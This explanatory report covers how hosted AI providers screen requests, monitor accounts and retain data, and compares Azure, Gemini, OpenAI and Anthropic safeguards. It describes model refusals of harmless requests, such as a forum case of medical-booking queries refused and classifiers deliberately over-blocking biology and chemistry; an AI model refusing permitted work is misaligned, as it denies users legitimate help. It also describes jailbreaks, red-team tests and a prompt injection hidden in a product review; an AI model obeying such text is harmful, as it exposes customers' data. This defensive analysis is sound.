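# Do Hosted AI Models and Their Built-in Safeguards Make Applications Safer?

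## What lies between a hosted model and the person using an application

A hosted AI model runs on the servers of the company that offers it, called the provider. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are both providers. A provider's customers include developers, businesses that build their own products on the model. They reach it through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. The end user is the person who uses a developer's product, often without knowing whose model writes the answers. The provider keeps the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

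Providers of hosted models screen requests and answers, watch accounts for signs of abuse and cut off customers who break the rules. Downloaded weights come without these safeguards, so a product built on a hosted model seems safer, though how much safer depends on where each safeguard operates and which harms it can catch.

### One request, start to finish

A hypothetical shop sells swimming-pool supplies and has a chat assistant on its website. A customer writes that an order is late and asks whether the acid cleaner in the garage can go in with the chlorine tablets in the meantime. The question is ordinary, but a wrong answer is dangerous because mixing the two gives off chlorine gas.

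The message first reaches the shop's own software, which adds the developer's instructions (talk only about pool supplies, never promise a refund), the earlier turns of the chat and the order record from the shop's database. The shop controls and can read all of this, while the customer sees only the chat window. The shop can also attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends this for tracing misuse to one person.

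The package then goes to the provider, where classifiers check it. A classifier, or filter, is an automated system, separate from the main model, that labels a request or an answer and can block it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once, each for one type of harm. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic may add its own instructions to steer the answer instead of blocking it, so text the shop never wrote can shape what its customer reads. The provider designs these checks, though some providers let developers adjust part of the screening. When a check blocks a request, the shop may get a policy area and a line of explanation, but not a measure of how close the decision was.

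If the request passes, the model writes an answer. Its only information about the situation comes from the shop's instructions, the customer's question and the order record. The provider does the safety training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Day to day, the shop can influence the model only through the text it sends.

More classifiers check the answer as it comes out. Anthropic's can stop a response partway through. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes holding back the whole answer until a further check finishes, which the customer sees as a pause. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean that anyone broke a rule.

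The answer returns to the shop, which can run checks that depend on its own business before the customer reads it. For example, the shop can check whether the refund terms match its real policy, whether the text contains another customer's address, and whether a question about mixing chemicals should go to a member of staff.

The provider may review conversations later, because some misuse shows only across many requests. Anthropic summarises interactions and analyses the summaries for patterns across each account, which requires stored data. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with its model Fable 5, since sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. Who can see this stored traffic depends partly on the customer's contract. Many business customers wanted zero data retention, meaning the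 provider does not store their requests and answers. As a compromise, Anthropic puts the logs in the customer's own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse them and send any flags to the customer's staff.

OpenAI can also act against the shop itself. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high-risk levels, OpenAI sends a warning and, usually after seven days, ends the organisation's access to the model. Safety identifiers let OpenAI block one end user instead. Without them, a single determined customer could cause the shop to lose its assistant.

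### The same shop on downloaded weights

Suppose the shop drops the provider, downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines.

| Layer | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, order data, customer accounts | Shop | Shop |
| Screening of requests | Provider, plus any filter the shop adds | Nobody, unless the shop installs a filter |
| Safety training | Provider | Whatever the model's maker put in; anyone with the weights can try to train it away |
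| Screening of answers | Provider, plus any filter the shop adds | Nobody, unless the shop installs a filter |
| Checks against the shop's own policies | Shop | Shop |
| Monitoring for abuse | Provider across its customers, shop for its own | Shop, for its own customers only |
| Cutting off an abuser | Provider or shop | Shop, on its own website only |

When OpenAI released two open-weight models, it warned in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that developers would in some contexts need extra safeguards to replicate the protections built into its API. It added that once the weights are released, OpenAI cannot add protections or revoke access.

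The shop can rebuild the two filters, but doing so takes work. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that the available safety tools often duplicate one another and fail to work together, a problem that most affects developers using open models. They also saw an advantage for these developers, who keep full control over their safety tools and run less risk from an unexpected change to the model. The shop cannot rebuild the provider's view across all its other customers, and it cannot do anything about a banned customer who downloads the same weights at home.

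### A refusal and a block

If the customer gets no answer about the acid, the model may have declined because of its safety training, or a classifier may have blocked the exchange. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a classifier's block carries a marker giving "refusal" as the reason the response stopped. The block technically counts as a successful response, so a shop that watches only its error rate will miss it. The model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text without the marker, so counting markers will miss them. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, however, had both kinds arriving under the same marker, so a developer who wants separate counts should test the endpoint in use (the particular way of reaching the model, with its own settings and safeguards).

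Model refusals and classifier blocks also have different remedies. When the model has misread a harmless question, clearer instructions may be enough. After a classifier block, resending the request to the same model usually brings another block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes using a fallback instead, which sends the request to a different, usually less capable model. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate security work and life-sciences research can trigger its classifiers.

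An attacker faces several obstacles with a hosted model, compared with one when they hold the model's weights. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer its safeguards should prevent, for example by wrapping the request in a story. On a hosted model, a jailbreak that works on the model still has to get past the provider's classifiers. Someone who holds the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, but they cannot retrain a classifier on a provider's server.

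### Counting attacks and false alarms

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful result. What counts as success depends on how much of the system is under test. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the protected system as

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

where P is the attacker's prompt and LLM the language model. An attack succeeds only if the prompt passes the inner filter, the answer passes the outer one, and a judge finds that the result serves the harmful goal. Tests of a bare model apply the judge alone. The false positive rate measures the cost of filtering: it is the share of harmless requests that a classifier flags.

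Suppose the pool shop tries 200 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless questions. With the filters off, 60 jailbreaks work, an attack success rate of 30%. With the filters on, the filters block 170 of the 200 jailbreaks. If those 170 include 54 of the 60 that work, six get through and the rate falls to 3%. If they instead include all 140 that would have failed anyway and only 30 that work, the rate falls only to 15%. The filters also flag 20 of the harmless questions, a false positive rate of 2%. At that rate, they would turn away 200 customers on a day with 10,000 harmless messages.

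*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examined a detector that scores harmfulness from signals inside the model, and found that it was more likely to remove attacks that would have failed than attacks that would have worked. The detector had a false positive rate of 5.7%. This is only one kind of detector, and the result may not hold for the classifiers providers run, but it is a good reason to distrust a count of blocked attacks alone.

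The measured success rate of attacks also depends on how success is judged and how many attempts are allowed. Researchers mostly use automated evaluators, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that these define success differently. One might count any answer that discusses toxic gas, while another might count only instructions that would work. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. If each attempt were independent, that would correspond to only about 7% per attempt, which sounds much safer.

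### Three kinds of harm

Jailbreak tests deal mainly with end users who want dangerous help, such as a customer who wants to make a toxic gas. Many provider classifiers target this kind of harm, but even here they work with partial information. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing in their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email can be a normal email, with the malicious content on the page it links to, which the model never receives. To refuse all such emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails in general. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

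An assistant can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it, such as by telling an honest customer that acid and chlorine mix safely or by inventing a refund. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, cites an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy. A classifier for weapons or malware isn't designed to stop a false statement about fares. François and colleagues argue that the debate over open models focuses on malicious actors and neglects well-meaning developers and unsuitable deployments, which they think account for many of today's most pressing risks.

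A third party can also manipulate the application. For example, a product review on the shop's website might contain a line telling the assistant to reveal recent customers' addresses. If the assistant obeys, this is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if they came from the developer or user. CoSAI analyses a similar attack on a chatbot connected to a database of personal details. It holds the model's maker accountable for the model's susceptibility to such instructions and for documenting known weaknesses. The application's developer is responsible for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data, and the organisation deploying it is responsible for deciding which data the chatbot may use. This proposed division of responsibility is not binding, but it places the most direct remedy, cutting off the chatbot's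 access to the data, outside the model.

Real cases do not always fit clear categories. CoSAI also mentions a customer who got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. In that case, the end user manipulated the chatbot, and the business was the intended victim.

### Two questions with separate answers

Whether safeguards make a particular application safer is a separate question from whether they make dangerous capabilities harder to get anywhere. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) makes a similar distinction. Assessing downstream safety means judging a system in its context of use, as engineers judge a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. Upstream safety covers concerns that extend beyond any one application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

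For the pool shop, the answers can easily differ. An excellent new classifier against biological weapons would close one source to people who want such weapons. It would do almost nothing for the shop's customers, who don't ask about them and would be as likely as before to get bad advice about acid. Conversely, the shop could run downloaded weights, limit the assistant to tracking parcels and send every question about chemicals to staff. That application would be quite safe, but anyone could still get the same weights and use them for something else.

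The effect of one provider's safeguards also depends on what other developers and users do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that some developers will always deploy models without safeguards, and that small teams with access to a model's weights can often remove them cheaply. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Given this, a block at one provider delays access to a capability more than it prevents it. The quantity to estimate is what Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and ordinary tools.

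### Overstated risk or false confidence

Published tests may make hosted applications look less safe than they are. Xin and colleagues found that nearly every jailbreak technique they evaluated could be detected by at least one safety filter, and concluded that earlier studies of bare models may have overestimated the attacks' practical success. An attacker on a hosted model also risks losing their account. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have doubts about safety inside the model, consider this an advantage of closed models because reviewing the hundreds of requests an account has made is far easier than judging each one as it arrives. They added that providers had published too little to show how well such monitoring worked.

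However, "at least one filter" is a generous standard, because a finished product may run only one or two of the filters in such a study. Each extra filter also adds its own false positives, and different filters can miss the same inputs.

Provider safeguards may instead give developers false confidence. A shop that hears its provider screens for harm may skip the refund check or give the assistant access to the whole customer database. When something goes wrong, CoSAI expects the model provider to blame the configuration and the application team to cite the model's limitations. This argument is based more on incentives than on a measured effect, but it fits the harms that provider classifiers do not screen for.

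Protection inside the model can still be useful. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of deployment, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. That seems right for the pool shop. A provider can sensibly train its model to refuse requests for a poison gas recipe, but the provider can't know the shop's refund policy unless the shop supplies it.

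## What developers can switch on and off at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

The pool shop would get different safeguards for the same assistant from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, sells models from OpenAI and others, and filters several kinds of content unless the customer changes the settings. Google's adjustable filters for its Gemini models are off by default. OpenAI leaves most content screening to the developer, but it checks for dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking requests and can shut out a customer over them. All three companies revise these settings often, so each entry below is dated.

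| | Microsoft Azure | Google Gemini | OpenAI API |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm; detection of jailbreaks and of copied text and code (June 2026) | Fixed protections only, for Gemini 2.5 and later (October 2026) | Biology and chemistry checks; cybersecurity checks on models rated High or Critical for hacking (November 2026) |
| Developer's choice | How severe content must be before a filter blocks it (June 2026) | Whether to turn on each adjustable filter, and how strictly (October 2026) | Moderation API and safety identifiers (August 2026) |
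| Needs approval | Turning off any of the four harm filters; ending human review of stored prompts (June 2026) | On Google Cloud, harm ratings without blocking, which only some customers can use (June 2026) | Zero data retention; wider access for biology or security work (November 2026) |
| Stays on regardless | Automated abuse review, which may continue after human review ends (May 2026) | Protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons (October 2026) | Scans of uploaded images for child sexual abuse (November 2026) |

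### Microsoft Azure

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure with filters and abuse detection it developed itself (April 2026). Microsoft would therefore be the pool shop's provider, although OpenAI made the model.

Azure's classifiers read each request and answer and grade the text as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, they block anything graded medium or high. In Microsoft's examples for violence (June 2026), the opinion that physical punishment does children no harm is low, advice on shooting a stranger without getting caught is medium, and a plan to threaten a hospital with explosives is high. Any customer can set the filter to block only high-severity text. The filter would then allow the advice on shooting a stranger, and only the model's safety training could prevent the model from giving it.

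The settings' names are easy to misread. A threshold of "Low" blocks the most content because it catches everything from low severity upwards, but Microsoft's June 2026 overview labelled it "Least restrictive". An older Microsoft guide, *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* (2024), correctly called it the strictest setting. A developer can check how strict a setting is by sending the filter a test sentence of known severity.

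Nobody can edit Microsoft's default filters. A developer who wants different thresholds creates a custom set, which Microsoft calls a guardrail, and assigns it to the model. Any customer can override the four harm filters this way, but deleting them requires Microsoft's approval (June 2026). Microsoft considers requests only from customers who are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme (June 2026). A small pool shop would probably not qualify.

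Azure also has an annotate-only mode, in which a classifier labels the text but lets it through, and the developer's software decides what to do. The shop could run jailbreak detection in this mode for a month to see how many ordinary customers it would have blocked. The mode is harder to get for the four harm categories. A Microsoft moderator said that annotation without blocking required approval, in reply to a developer who complained that the default filters were interfering with customers' phone numbers (Rehman (2025), in *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*).

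Two optional filters are more relevant to the shop's own risks. One looks for instructions hidden in documents, but only in text that the developer has marked as a document, so it would miss product reviews that the shop pastes into its instructions unmarked. The other, called groundedness detection, compares an answer with source material and flags statements that the source does not support. It might catch an invented refund if the shop supplies its refund policy. In April 2026, however, it worked in only four regions and only for streamed answers, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them.

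Defaults can also change without any action by the developer. In 2024, Azure's jailbreak detection was off unless the customer turned it on, but by June 2026 it was part of the default settings. Microsoft trained and tested the harm filters on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others.

A more serious weakness is that if the filter is offline or too slow, Azure sends the answer unfiltered, with the usual success code. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* (April 2026), the only sign is an error message inside the filter results. A shop that doesn't want to show unfiltered answers has to check for that message itself and withhold the answer.

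The settings change again if the assistant becomes an agent, meaning the model can use tools such as an order database. An agent's guardrail replaces the one on the underlying model, so a strict filter on the model gives no protection once somebody assigns a looser one to the agent. Azure can also scan what the agent sends to a tool and what comes back, but in June 2026 this was still a preview feature that the developer had to configure.

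Separately from the filters, Azure monitors accounts for repeated signs of abuse. When it finds them, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, first by automated systems and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off human review and the storage of prompts and answers for abuse monitoring, though automated review may continue (May 2026). If the automated review finds severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access, or ask the customer to accept human review again to avoid further limits.

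### Google Gemini

Google's *Safety settings* lists five adjustable filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. As of October 2026, all five are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google cites the model's "inherent safety" as the reason. By default, Google therefore relies on safety training, while Azure adds a second system.

Other protections stay on whatever the developer chooses. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* (October 2026) lists protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, along with a fixed filter that blocks answers likely to expose sensitive personal data, such as bank account numbers. The shop gets these automatically, but by default it gets no separate check on insults or ordinary violent content. Whether its customers would see more of either than on Azure depends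 on how well the model behaves without that check, which cannot be determined from the default settings alone.

Developers who turn on a safety filter in the Gemini API set a threshold for the probability that content is unsafe, not for how much harm it could do. Google illustrates this with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might get a higher probability score even though the second describes a worse injury.

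The same model behaves differently when a developer reaches it through Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses. According to Google's *Safety and content filters* (June 2026), the default method blocks content if either its probability or its severity reaches the threshold. Thresholds set in the platform's web console use only probability. Two colleagues at the shop could therefore choose the same threshold, one in code and one in the console, and have different content blocked.

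The dangerous-content filter estimates whether text promotes something dangerous, not whether the chemistry is right. It might flag an answer that told a customer to mix acid with chlorine tablets, but it might miss one that confidently said "yes, that's fine." The shop would have to test this with its own questions.

Google's filter has two settings that don't block content. "Off" stops the filter and returns no ratings, while "Block none" still returns ratings so that the developer's software can decide whether to block, much like annotation on Azure. In June 2026, only some Google Cloud customers could use "Block none".

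Google does not update the adjustable filters for a model version it has already released. This keeps the shop's test results valid for longer, but the shop may have to move to a newer model to get a better filter. Developers should set each threshold explicitly, because the June 2026 documentation gave the default as "off" in one place and as a medium threshold in another.

### OpenAI

Developers who buy from OpenAI directly can use its Moderation API, a free service that scores text for harmful content. OpenAI recommends it but does not require it, and suggests that developers may prefer to build their own filter (August 2026). Developers can request the scores along with the model's answer, but their own software has to act on them. To get something like Azure's default screening for hate and violence, the pool shop must set it up itself.

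OpenAI's compulsory checks mainly cover rarer and more serious misuse. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and currently acts against suspicious ones about biology and chemistry. Its *Cybersecurity checks* (November 2026) describes further monitoring for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical on its own scale of dangerous capabilities. A company that sells security software might buy one of these models, though a pool shop would have no reason to.

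Suppose one visitor to the shop's website spends several evenings asking how to turn pool chemicals into a weapon. OpenAI receives these requests under the shop's account, along with other customers' questions about late parcels. If the shop uses GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, the first effect may be delay. OpenAI explained in June 2026 that a high volume of risky requests can trigger extra checks on every request from an account that uses these models, whatever the subject. The shop then gets the error messages and the warning email, and if the requests continue, it can lose access to the model for all its customers.

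A safety identifier would let OpenAI block only that visitor. OpenAI leaves identifiers optional (November 2026). An identifier sent through one API does not carry over to another, so a shop that adds voice chat has to send it there too. For visitors who have not logged in, the shop can send a code for the browsing session, though a blocked visitor could presumably return by starting a new session. OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations.

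OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier that it has cut off for a biology or chemistry violation, even if the block was a mistake. Under its cybersecurity process, by contrast, it suspends an identified user only after human review and warnings. The suspension is temporary, and the developer can ask support to end it early.

Researchers and security professionals whose legitimate work triggers these checks can apply for OpenAI's Trusted Access. Approval for cybersecurity work is specific to the person or service, the project and the model. In managed workspaces, a company cannot extend it to its customers, so a security firm could use the wider access for its own staff but not build it into a product for sale. OpenAI also advises developers whose applications can take sensitive security actions to stop those actions when the system that reviews them is unavailable, whereas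 Azure lets requests through when its content filter fails.

### What zero data retention changes

A provider that doesn't store requests can miss misuse spread over several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or which security tools might notice an intruder. Each question could come from an honest administrator.

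OpenAI normally keeps prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. With approval, a customer can choose zero data retention. A milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps prompts and answers out of the logs but leaves features that store data available (November 2026). Under either arrangement, some features are unsafe for confidential material because uploaded files, batch jobs and stored conversations can remain on OpenAI's servers.

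Zero data retention leaves OpenAI's checks on and can make them more intrusive. For customers with this arrangement, OpenAI blocks individual cybersecurity requests in addition to its usual account-level enforcement, and an error can interrupt an answer partway through. A single request often reveals less about someone's purpose than a month of requests, so these blocks will probably stop some legitimate work that OpenAI would have allowed if it had a longer record.

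OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while the records stay in storage that the customer controls. Automated systems examine the requests there and send OpenAI the type and severity of any alert, but not the text. The customer sees the full alert and can share the conversation with OpenAI to appeal. OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversation on their own to correct an error, so the customer has to do more of the investigation.

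OpenAI lets developers retrieve alerts when a model may have moved, opened or destroyed data that it should not have. These alerts have a similar gap, because OpenAI leaves the reason blank when the request came from a customer with zero data retention (September 2026). The shop would learn the general type of problem and which request caused it, but would have to check its own records for the rest.

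Zero data retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images it suspects show child sexual abuse, whatever the customer's settings. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. It may then keep encrypted records that staff do not ordinarily read, or keep flagged content for staff to review where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

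Anthropic instead required 30 days of storage for its most capable models, even though, as Axios reported, it expected the rule to be unpopular with customers and risky for its business. It has since softened the rule by offering eligible businesses temporary zero data retention for their internal applications, until they can move to the customer-controlled storage it is introducing (*Covered Models*, November 2026). Its classifiers and enforcement still apply to that traffic. Anthropic's *API and data retention* (November 2026) says the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention. The two companies differ mainly over who should hold the records.

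### An Azure developer with the loosest filters

Mujtaba (2026) posted *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* to Microsoft's support forum on 14 April 2026, asking for help with an application that kept refusing harmless requests, such as booking medical appointments and using features of a job website. Mujtaba had set the violence and self-harm filters to "Lowest blocking" for both requests and answers, but the application still returned "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request."

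In reply, another forum user suspected jailbreak detection or a safety layer that customers cannot adjust. A Microsoft moderator suggested trying GPT-5.1 or 5.2, because GPT-5.4 seemed somewhat more restrictive, and recommended applying for permission to turn the filters off. The refusals reportedly stopped after Mujtaba moved the GPT-5.4 mini model from one Azure region in the eastern United States to another. The other user thought server load or a staggered safety update might explain the change, but nobody established the cause.

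The form of a refusal helps developers tell whether it came from Azure's filter or from the model. When the filter blocks a request, the developer's software receives an error with the code "content_filter". When it blocks an answer, the response lists "content_filter" as the reason it stopped. A polite refusal in an otherwise normal response usually comes from the model, and no filter setting can change the model's training. Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* demonstrates this difference by having students ask for an offensive joke, which the model may decline to tell even though the filter would have allowed it.

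| What the developer's software receives | Probable source | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Azure: "content_filter" as error code or stop reason (April 2026) | Azure's filter | A looser threshold, or approval to turn the filter off |
| Azure: an apology in a response that ended normally (April 2026) | The model | Clearer instructions or another model |
| Google Cloud: "SAFETY" (June 2026) | An adjustable filter | A looser threshold |
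| Google Cloud: "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" or "SPII" (June 2026) | A fixed filter | Changing the request; no setting will help |
| OpenAI: "cyber_policy" (November 2026) | A cybersecurity check | Support, or Trusted Access for approved work |
| OpenAI: "identifier blocked" (November 2026) | A block on one end user | Nothing at present |

The model is the most likely explanation, but Mujtaba's post did not include the raw responses needed to confirm it. An application can catch a filter error and display its own apology, which looks the same on screen as one from the model. Mujtaba also mentioned loosening only two of the four harm filters, so the hate filter, the sexual-content filter and jailbreak detection may still have been at their defaults.

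A developer with the same problem should first save the complete response, including the filter's labels for each category. If the labels show a block, the developer can adjust that filter and resend the request. If they don't, the developer can resend the request without the application's own instructions, since an overcautious line there can cause refusals, and then try another model.

The change of region is harder to interpret. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so a few successes after a move might be luck. The developer would need to send the same set of requests to both regions many times, with identical models, versions and filters. If refusals still differed clearly, the cause would probably be on Microsoft's side, and only Microsoft could identify it.

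The moderator's advice to seek approval to turn off the filters deserves caution for the same reason. If the model caused the refusals, turning off the filters would remove a protection without stopping the refusals.

### The same model from a reseller

Microsoft resells OpenAI's models on Azure with its own filters and abuse monitoring. OpenAI does not receive the prompts, and the models do not connect to OpenAI's services (May 2026). A user whom OpenAI has blocked in one application would presumably not be blocked in another that runs on Azure. Appeals also go to Microsoft, which usually gives a customer the chance to explain or fix a problem before suspending access, except in severe or recurring cases (July 2025).

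Azure's catalogue also includes models from other makers, and the default filters may not cover all of them. Microsoft said in June 2026 that content filtering was unavailable for some types of model.

Anthropic's models vary less from one seller to another. Its rules for the most capable Claude models, including the 30-day storage requirement, apply on every platform that offers them. Who holds the data depends on the service. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from several companies, stored conversations remain in Amazon's environment. On Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service for Amazon customers, Anthropic handles the data. Reporting only that an application "uses Claude on Amazon" therefore doesn't identify who stores its customers' conversations. Google Cloud also has one version that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages (November 2026).

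Some developers buy model access through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs one that can forward OpenAI's safety identifiers, but as of August 2026 developers using some request formats must put the identifier in a gateway-specific field. If the pool shop moved to this gateway and left that field out, its assistant would work as before, but OpenAI could no longer tell the shop's visitors apart.

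## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model sold with two sets of safeguards

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI use different models as well as different settings, so comparing them can't show how much safeguards add. Anthropic came closer to a fair comparison on 9 June 2026, when it released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for both. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which came with extra safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have their own *System Card* (2026), followed in the same two forms in September.

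### What the extra safeguards take away

At launch, Anthropic announced new Fable 5 classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). In Anthropic's own chat apps, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice.

Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity because its classifiers kept passing requests to Opus 4.8. In subjects where the classifiers didn't trigger, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 performed about equally well. When Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests instead of passing them on, Fable 5 made no progress on the hacking tests.

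Those tests used undisguised requests, but other testers did try to get past the classifiers. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. That partial success deserves more weight than the failure of the 30 published techniques, because a provider can prepare for published techniques and a determined attacker would have more time than the institute did.

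For most developers, the difference between the two versions matters less than these results suggest. Both had the same safety training, and Anthropic expects them to resist prompt injection about equally well. The extra classifiers also don't prevent the model from inventing refunds.

The system card also reports that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the instructions in its chat product, claude.ai. The API doesn't include those changes, so an application built on it, such as one for teenagers, would need its own instructions.

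### Four classes of cybersecurity request

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes rather than banning them all. A blanket ban would have been simpler to enforce, but it would have shut out people who repair software as well as those who attack it.

| Class | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block all of it |
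| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, studying how existing malware works | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

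The second class includes ordinary paid work. A penetration tester breaks into a company's systems with its permission, and the tester's requests can look the same as an attacker's. They differ in who is asking and who authorised the work, which a classifier can't determine from the text. Anthropic therefore blocks these requests on Fable 5 and sells Mythos 5 to organisations it has checked. A small security firm without that access loses the capability even if all its work is legal.

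The boundary between the second and third classes can move. Finding a flaw counts as high-risk only if other widely available models can't find it, so the same request could become low-risk after a competitor releases a stronger model. A developer who builds a code-checking product on Fable 5 can't assume today's pattern of blocks will last.

These four classes don't cover some problems that worry developers, such as fraud that involves no hacking and prompts that make Claude reveal its system prompt (the instructions it receives before a conversation). Anthropic runs separate classifiers for some of the excluded subjects. It doesn't regard revealing a system prompt as a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes its own system prompts. A developer who puts a password or a confidential discount rule in a system prompt can't count on these classifiers to protect it.

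### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Classifiers can block harmless requests or allow harmful ones, and the provider can choose which mistake it prefers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifier still blocks. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and a day's traffic contains 20 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones. Blocking everything above 60 might stop 15 of the harmful requests and 200 of the harmless ones. Lowering the limit to 30 might stop 19 of the harmful requests, but also 3,000 of the harmless ones. The lower limit would therefore block 700 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That could be reasonable if the harmful request concerns a pathogen, but not if it concerns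 a rude joke.

The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. A prompt that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only the harmless requests in the margin, while the dangerous ones stay blocked. Anthropic placed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this minor category. An attack success rate that counts every bypassed block as a success will therefore make a system with a wide margin look worse than it is.

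At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks, so it is not a false positive rate. It also averages over very different customers, so a security company might see blocks often and a travel agency none.

The margin was widest in biology and chemistry, where Fable 5 initially handed over most requests. Anthropic had found cause for concern in its tests. In one, six teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with plant disease specialists, which suggested that the model could make up for missing expertise. Six teams are too few to show how large the effect is, but Anthropic didn't want to wait for certainty before restricting the subject.

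Harmful and useful biology are also hard to separate by topic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

This choice could have hurt the pool shop from the earlier example. A classifier that blocks most chemistry to guard against chemical weapons might have flagged a customer's question about acid and chlorine. In the API, a blocked request gets no answer unless the developer has arranged a fallback, so the customer in the garage could have been left without a warning about toxic gas.

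Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August by rewriting the rules that define harmful and harmless content, consulting experts and retraining the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 became more useful for interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying biology. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, and Anthropic doesn't recommend the model for professional drug development.

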